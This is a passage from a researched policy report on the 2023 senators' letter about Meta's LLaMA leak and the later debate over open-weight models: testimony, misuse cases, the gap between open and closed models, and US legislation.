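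Meta did so within months. On 10 August it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough to run on a laptop, and eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026) reported that a version of Muse Spark would follow. On 15 October Meta announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that the model was available to download. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as Muse Spark 1.2. It has 816 billion parameters, about 12 times as many as the largest LLaMA, but uses only 42 billion at a time. According to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026), Apple ran it on four linked Macs at more than 36 tokens per second.

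Zuckerberg explained the return to open weights in a 6,500-word essay in August. According to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026), he argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and that the United States needed open models good enough to compete with Chinese models from DeepSeek and Moonshot. He wanted Washington to remove obstacles for American developers and opposed restricting access to foreign open models. Nolan suggested that Meta, whose recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, also saw open weights as a way to stand out and win political support.

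AiSeek noted that Muse Spark Open was less capable than Muse Wonder, which Meta had released three days earlier without open weights. So by late 2026 Meta was deciding model by model whether to release the weights, which is roughly what the senators had asked about. But its stated reasons for opening Muse Spark were about competition and the concentration of power.

### The nine questions and the public record

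Meta trained Llama 4 partly on its users' public posts and chats. *A Comparative Study of Task Adaptation Techniques of Large Language Models* (2025) states that Meta had used none of its users' data to train Llama 2. This is slightly surprising, because Zuckerberg had told Fridman that the new version would use some more data "from across our services". He may have meant a version for Meta's own products, or the plan may have changed.

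The senators had begun question 8 by repeating the LLaMA paper's claim that Meta had used no proprietary or inaccessible data. A group of authors later challenged Meta's account of its data in court. According to AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc*, Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and others sued on 7 July 2023, a month after the letter, alleging that Meta had trained LLaMA and its successors on pirated books. They said Meta had obtained the books through BitTorrent, the same technology people used to spread LLaMA. The judge ruled that training on their works was fair use. Law360's case page, *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2023, still updated), shows that in July 2026 he told the authors to wait before appealing.

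The table sets the senators' questions beside what Meta and others have made public since.

| Question | Subject | What the public record shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Risk assessment and vetting before the release | Meta counted more than 100,000 requests for access. The New York Times reported 4,000 recipients and resistance from Meta's lawyers and policy staff. Meta's vetting criteria and any risk assessment remain private. |
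| 2 | Limiting the damage and tracking misuse | Meta's takedown notice to GitHub is public. There are no published findings on LLaMA's use in fraud or spam. |
| 3 | Preventing harmful responses | Meta did not train LLaMA to refuse requests. It did train Llama 2's chat versions to refuse. |
| 4 | Changes and lessons after the leak | Meta dropped case-by-case approval with Llama 2, but has not published a review of the leak. |
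| 5 | Alternatives to handing over the weights | Meta offered the first Muse Spark to partners through an API in 2026. Whether it considered this for LLaMA is unclear. |
| 6 | Rules for withholding models | The Frontier AI Framework has set them out since 2025, for catastrophic risks only. |
| 7 | Risk evaluation and a public report | The Llama 2 paper has a long section on safety tests and training. |
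| 8 | User data in LLaMA | The LLaMA paper lists no Meta product among its sources. Meta has not publicly answered the senators' broader question about data derived from its users. |
| 9 | User data in AI research generally | Meta used none for Llama 2, but used public posts and conversations with its assistant for Llama 4. |

The figures for question 1 are hard to interpret. Meta gave its count of requests in July 2023, so the total includes people who applied after the leak had made LLaMA famous. If the 4,000 recipients come from the same period, Meta approved fewer than one request in 25. Strict vetting or a small team with an enormous backlog could equally explain that rate, which is also weak evidence about the first week, when the leaker got the files.

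The answers are better for later models than for LLaMA itself. Meta wanted businesses to use Llama 2, so it had a commercial reason to explain how it tested that model. It had much less reason to revisit the embarrassing leak in March.

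## The dispute over open-weight models since the letter

Two days after Blumenthal and Hawley sent the letter, VentureBeat published criticism of it from researchers, company founders and a policy analyst. Blumenthal raised the letter at the subcommittee's hearing on 25 July 2023 and asked the witnesses about open models. All three witnesses, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, shared his worries, and nobody at the hearing defended open release. The witnesses and the letter's critics disagreed about the same issues but never answered each other directly.

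### How dangerous LLaMA was

Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, accepted that people could use LLaMA for disinformation or spam. He supported its release anyway, because it was smaller and less capable than the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It was also not dramatically bigger than models volunteers had already published, such as EleutherAI's 20-billion-parameter model. He did not consider the release "an unacceptable risk".

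Amodei mostly agreed about LLaMA. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he said that the risks of the open models released so far were "relatively limited" and that, on a narrow reading, he wasn't sure he had an objection. But he expected the most advanced models to help people misuse biology within two or three years, and thought that open models were going down "a very dangerous path". He and Manning therefore disagreed mainly about whether to judge LLaMA by itself or as a precedent. Manning's argument supports releasing only weak models.

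Manning also said that it is often better to regulate how people use a technology than whether they can get it. Fraud is illegal whichever tool the fraudster uses, and a law against fraud doesn't hinder honest researchers. Amodei gave the best reply in his testimony, where he pointed out that a company can no longer monitor use or revoke access after an uncontrolled release. Prosecutors can still charge someone who commits fraud with a downloaded model, but police have to find that person without a company's records of what the model wrote.

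Amodei runs a company that sells access to closed models, so restrictions on open ones would hurt its competitors. This is a reason to be careful with his forecasts, but his account of what a provider can and can't do is accurate. Some of the letter's critics also had commercial interests. Vipul Ved Prakash ran Together, the company behind an open reproduction of LLaMA's training data. William Falcon ran Lightning AI and had created a popular open source programming tool.

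Falcon told VentureBeat that it "almost feels like OpenAI and Congress are working together now". Steven Weber, a Berkeley professor, thought that Microsoft was using OpenAI to attack open models, much as it had once attacked the free operating system Linux. Neither offered evidence of coordination. Hawley's opening statement at the hearing also counts against the theory, because he called control of AI by a few corporations "the true nightmare" and criticised Microsoft and other companies by name. The senators could still have helped OpenAI without meaning to.

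### Spam, programming languages and uranium

Prakash, who had helped build a widely used anti-spam system, said spammers would not use LLaMA because they had much cheaper ways to write their messages. This is convincing for spam sent in identical copies to millions of people, but less so for the senators' own example, a fake note from a son who needs money. That kind of fraud depends on persuading a particular person, and the main expense is the time someone spends writing to them.

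*Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, quotes Bengio as saying that people can tune a publicly released model very cheaply for a task such as trolling, without paying the roughly $100 million it takes to train one. The Stanford team had already shown with Alpaca that a released model could be tuned cheaply.

Prakash also compared language models to programming languages, which society doesn't restrict even though some people write malicious programs with them. Russell compared them to enriched uranium. He said that if a company sold uranium in supermarkets and a customer made a bomb from it, the company should bear some of the liability, even if the packet had carried a warning.

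Neither analogy fits LLaMA well. Enriched uranium has no ordinary household use, but an open model has many harmless uses. An open model also does some of the work for people who lack the skill, while a programming language is of little use to a criminal who can't program. Bengio told the senators that bad actors will need less expertise to exploit models as the models improve. If he is right, Prakash's comparison will become less accurate with each generation.

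Russell suggested that the open source community should start thinking about whether it should be liable for releasing things that are "ripe for misuse". Unlike a ban, liability has the advantage of not requiring officials to decide beforehand which models are too dangerous. But a court would have to trace a harmful output to a particular model and then to its developer, which Russell listed as a separate problem. The threat of lawsuits would also probably deter a university or a small company more than it would deter Meta. Bengio preferred checks before release, with the government defining which systems are dangerous and updating the definition as the technology changes. He also wanted universities to set up ethics boards for AI research.

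### Intimidation and foreign models

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the letter a "nasty gram" with an unspoken "or else". He predicted that lawmakers would start pressuring the companies that host open models or do business with their developers, and so regulate open source without passing a law.

Legislators need information before they write laws, and the senators had only asked questions. Meta doesn't seem to have been very intimidated, since it later released Llama 2 more openly, though a start-up with no lawyers might have reacted differently. Thierer's prediction about indirect pressure has held up better. In 2026 two House committees asked Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of the coding tool Cursor, for documents about their use of open-weight models. But the committees were concerned that the models were Chinese and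 did not object to open weights in general.

Manning and William Falcon also pointed to a new model from the Technology Innovation Institute, which the government of the United Arab Emirates backs. The model, also called Falcon, had 40 billion parameters, and they considered it even better than LLaMA. Manning concluded, too quickly, that it "wouldn't have made much difference" whether Meta had released LLaMA. The Emirati model came out months after the leak, and by then developers had built llama.cpp, Alpaca and much else around LLaMA.

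William Falcon made a version of the point that is harder to answer. He asked what the US government could do about the model: "Tell the UAE they can't make the model public?" Bengio saw the same difficulty and told the senators that every country would have to follow some basic safety rules, because otherwise a rogue actor could go elsewhere. He said the United States should try to agree on these rules with China first.

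### Misuse since 2023

In March 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan said that there seemed to be no documented cases of malicious use of language models. There are now many, although it is often hard to tell how much open weights contributed.

At the July hearing, Blumenthal gave a better example of the risk of open weights than any in the letter. He said that a group had made a version of Stable Diffusion specifically to create sexual material without the consent of the people shown. Openness clearly mattered here because the group had to alter the model itself, which a company can refuse to allow if it keeps its weights private.

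Propagandists have used Meta's later models. The security company Recorded Future reported in September 2025 that CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, was running uncensored versions of Llama 3 on its own machines. Propagandists can also write fake news themselves or try to get it from a closed model, but because CopyCop ran Llama 3 itself, no provider could read its prompts or close its account.

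The best recent evidence concerns cyberattacks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Johnson (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that attackers were combining software meant for security testing with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, said his firm was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave the agent only rudimentary instructions, and it found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes.

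Loui said that older open models such as China's DeepSeek could become powerful hacking tools in the right hands, and that their safeguards were easy to overcome. Further training can also remove a downloadable model's refusals. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party describes how an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October, reportedly with an open source tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

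The NCSC's mention of API resellers means that attackers were getting access to closed models too. The agency also said that the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency found the tools gave the typical attacker "no new capability", and that the changes were in the speed, scale, persistence and cost of attacks. Open models contributed to the low cost, and they are harder to take away from an attacker than access through a reseller.

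These cases support the senators' general warning about bad actors more than their specific fears about LLaMA. The attackers used newer and far more capable models, and the senators had written mostly about scams and harassment.

### The gap between open and closed models

Manning had defended LLaMA's release partly because the model was well behind the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap between open-weight and closed models as the number of days from when a closed model reached a given benchmark score to when an open-weight model matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

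Other estimates are a little longer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete, and cited a general estimate of four months from the research group Epoch AI. In October Epoch AI estimated six to seven months for cybersecurity alone.

The House committees were more alarmed about cybersecurity. They cited a report by an American AI developer that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, could build complete cyberattacks on its own about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The unnamed developer competes with Zhipu, so the comparison deserves some caution, but NIST, the US standards agency, separately identified Zhipu's model as the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far.

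If these estimates are roughly right, a company that withholds a dangerous model gains a few months before people can download something similar. In that time, defenders can use the closed model to find weaknesses first. Johnson reported that by November organisations were patching so many flaws found by AI that the patching seemed to be causing outages. But the delay is so short that Manning's argument is not very reassuring now.

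The leading open-weight developers have also changed. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, lists the key open-weight releases by date. The 2023 entries begin with LLaMA and Llama 2 and include no Chinese models, but every model listed from February to July 2026 is Chinese. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) calls Chinese laboratories "the global default" for open weights.

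William Falcon's question about the Emirates is therefore much more pressing than it was in 2023, when Meta was the most important company releasing strong open models and two senators could at least hope to influence it. A similar letter to Meta today would not affect the models that worry the House committees most, and Moonshot and Zhipu have little reason to answer one.

### US policy on open weights

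The senators' first major proposal after the hearing was a framework for AI legislation in September 2023. The *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), archived by AGORA, would require companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, they would have to test models before deployment and report serious incidents. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) described this as restricting work on such models to licensed companies.

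The framework does not mention the letter or open weights. It could still have affected open releases, because the senators also wanted export controls to limit the transfer of advanced models to China and Russia. Publishing weights online transfers them to everyone, so strict controls would prevent the open release of any model they covered. LLaMA itself was much weaker than GPT-4 and might not have needed a licence.

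Senator Jon Ossoff raised this problem at a hearing on the framework on 12 September. According to Tiber Creek Group's *Oversight of AI* (2023), he worried that less sophisticated models could spread and cause significant harm, and asked where the threshold should be. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, called this a critical question that the industry was still working on, particularly for open source models. He also warned against making licences so hard to get that only a few major companies could obtain them.

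The Commerce Department reached a more permissive conclusion. In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden had directed the department to study the subject. Its telecommunications agency, the NTIA, received 332 public comments and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024. Dual-use foundation models are powerful general models that could also pose serious security risks. The NTIA considered restricting the weights of such models, monitoring them, or simply promoting openness. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and build up the ability to respond, but not restrict the weights for the time being. This was close to Manning's position, but allowed for a change of course if models became more dangerous. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and set out to encourage open-weight models.

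Hawley and Blumenthal returned to the subject on 29 September 2025, when they introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate. The bill would require developers of advanced AI systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over their code, training data and weights on request. Nobody could deploy such a system without complying, and violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill's definition of "deploy" includes "releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system", though the bill does not mention the letter.

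The bill would not ban open release. A developer must take part in the tests, but the text doesn't require the model to pass them, so the developer could then publish the weights even if the results were worrying. Anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system also counts as a developer, which could include people who fine-tune a large open-weight model.

It would not have covered LLaMA. The bill applies to systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token:

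6 × 65.2 billion parameters × 1.4 trillion tokens ≈ 5.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations

The largest LLaMA therefore used about 1/180 of the computing needed to reach the threshold. Some much stronger open models could fall below it too. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion parameters at a time, so by the same rule Meta would have had to train it on about 400 trillion tokens to reach 10<sup>26</sup>. This estimate leaves out later stages such as reinforcement learning, which can add a lot of computing. The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it. The U.S. Senate bill was still a proposal in February 2026.

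In June 2026 the government showed how much easier it is to control a closed model than an open one. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreigner could use two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide. This is the power to revoke access that Amodei had described to the senators. The shutdown also gave businesses a reason to prefer open weights, since nobody else can switch off a model that runs on their own computers.

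Washington considered banning Chinese open-weight models that summer but decided against it, according to Mozilla. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that by mid-October the government had not put the models' developers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, over claims that they had copied American models. Meanwhile, Congress was advancing a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

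In their report, published on 20 November, the House committees found that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because these were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best closed ones. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere had used the Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The committees complained that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price businesses wanted, and headed their first group of recommendations "Build the American Alternative".
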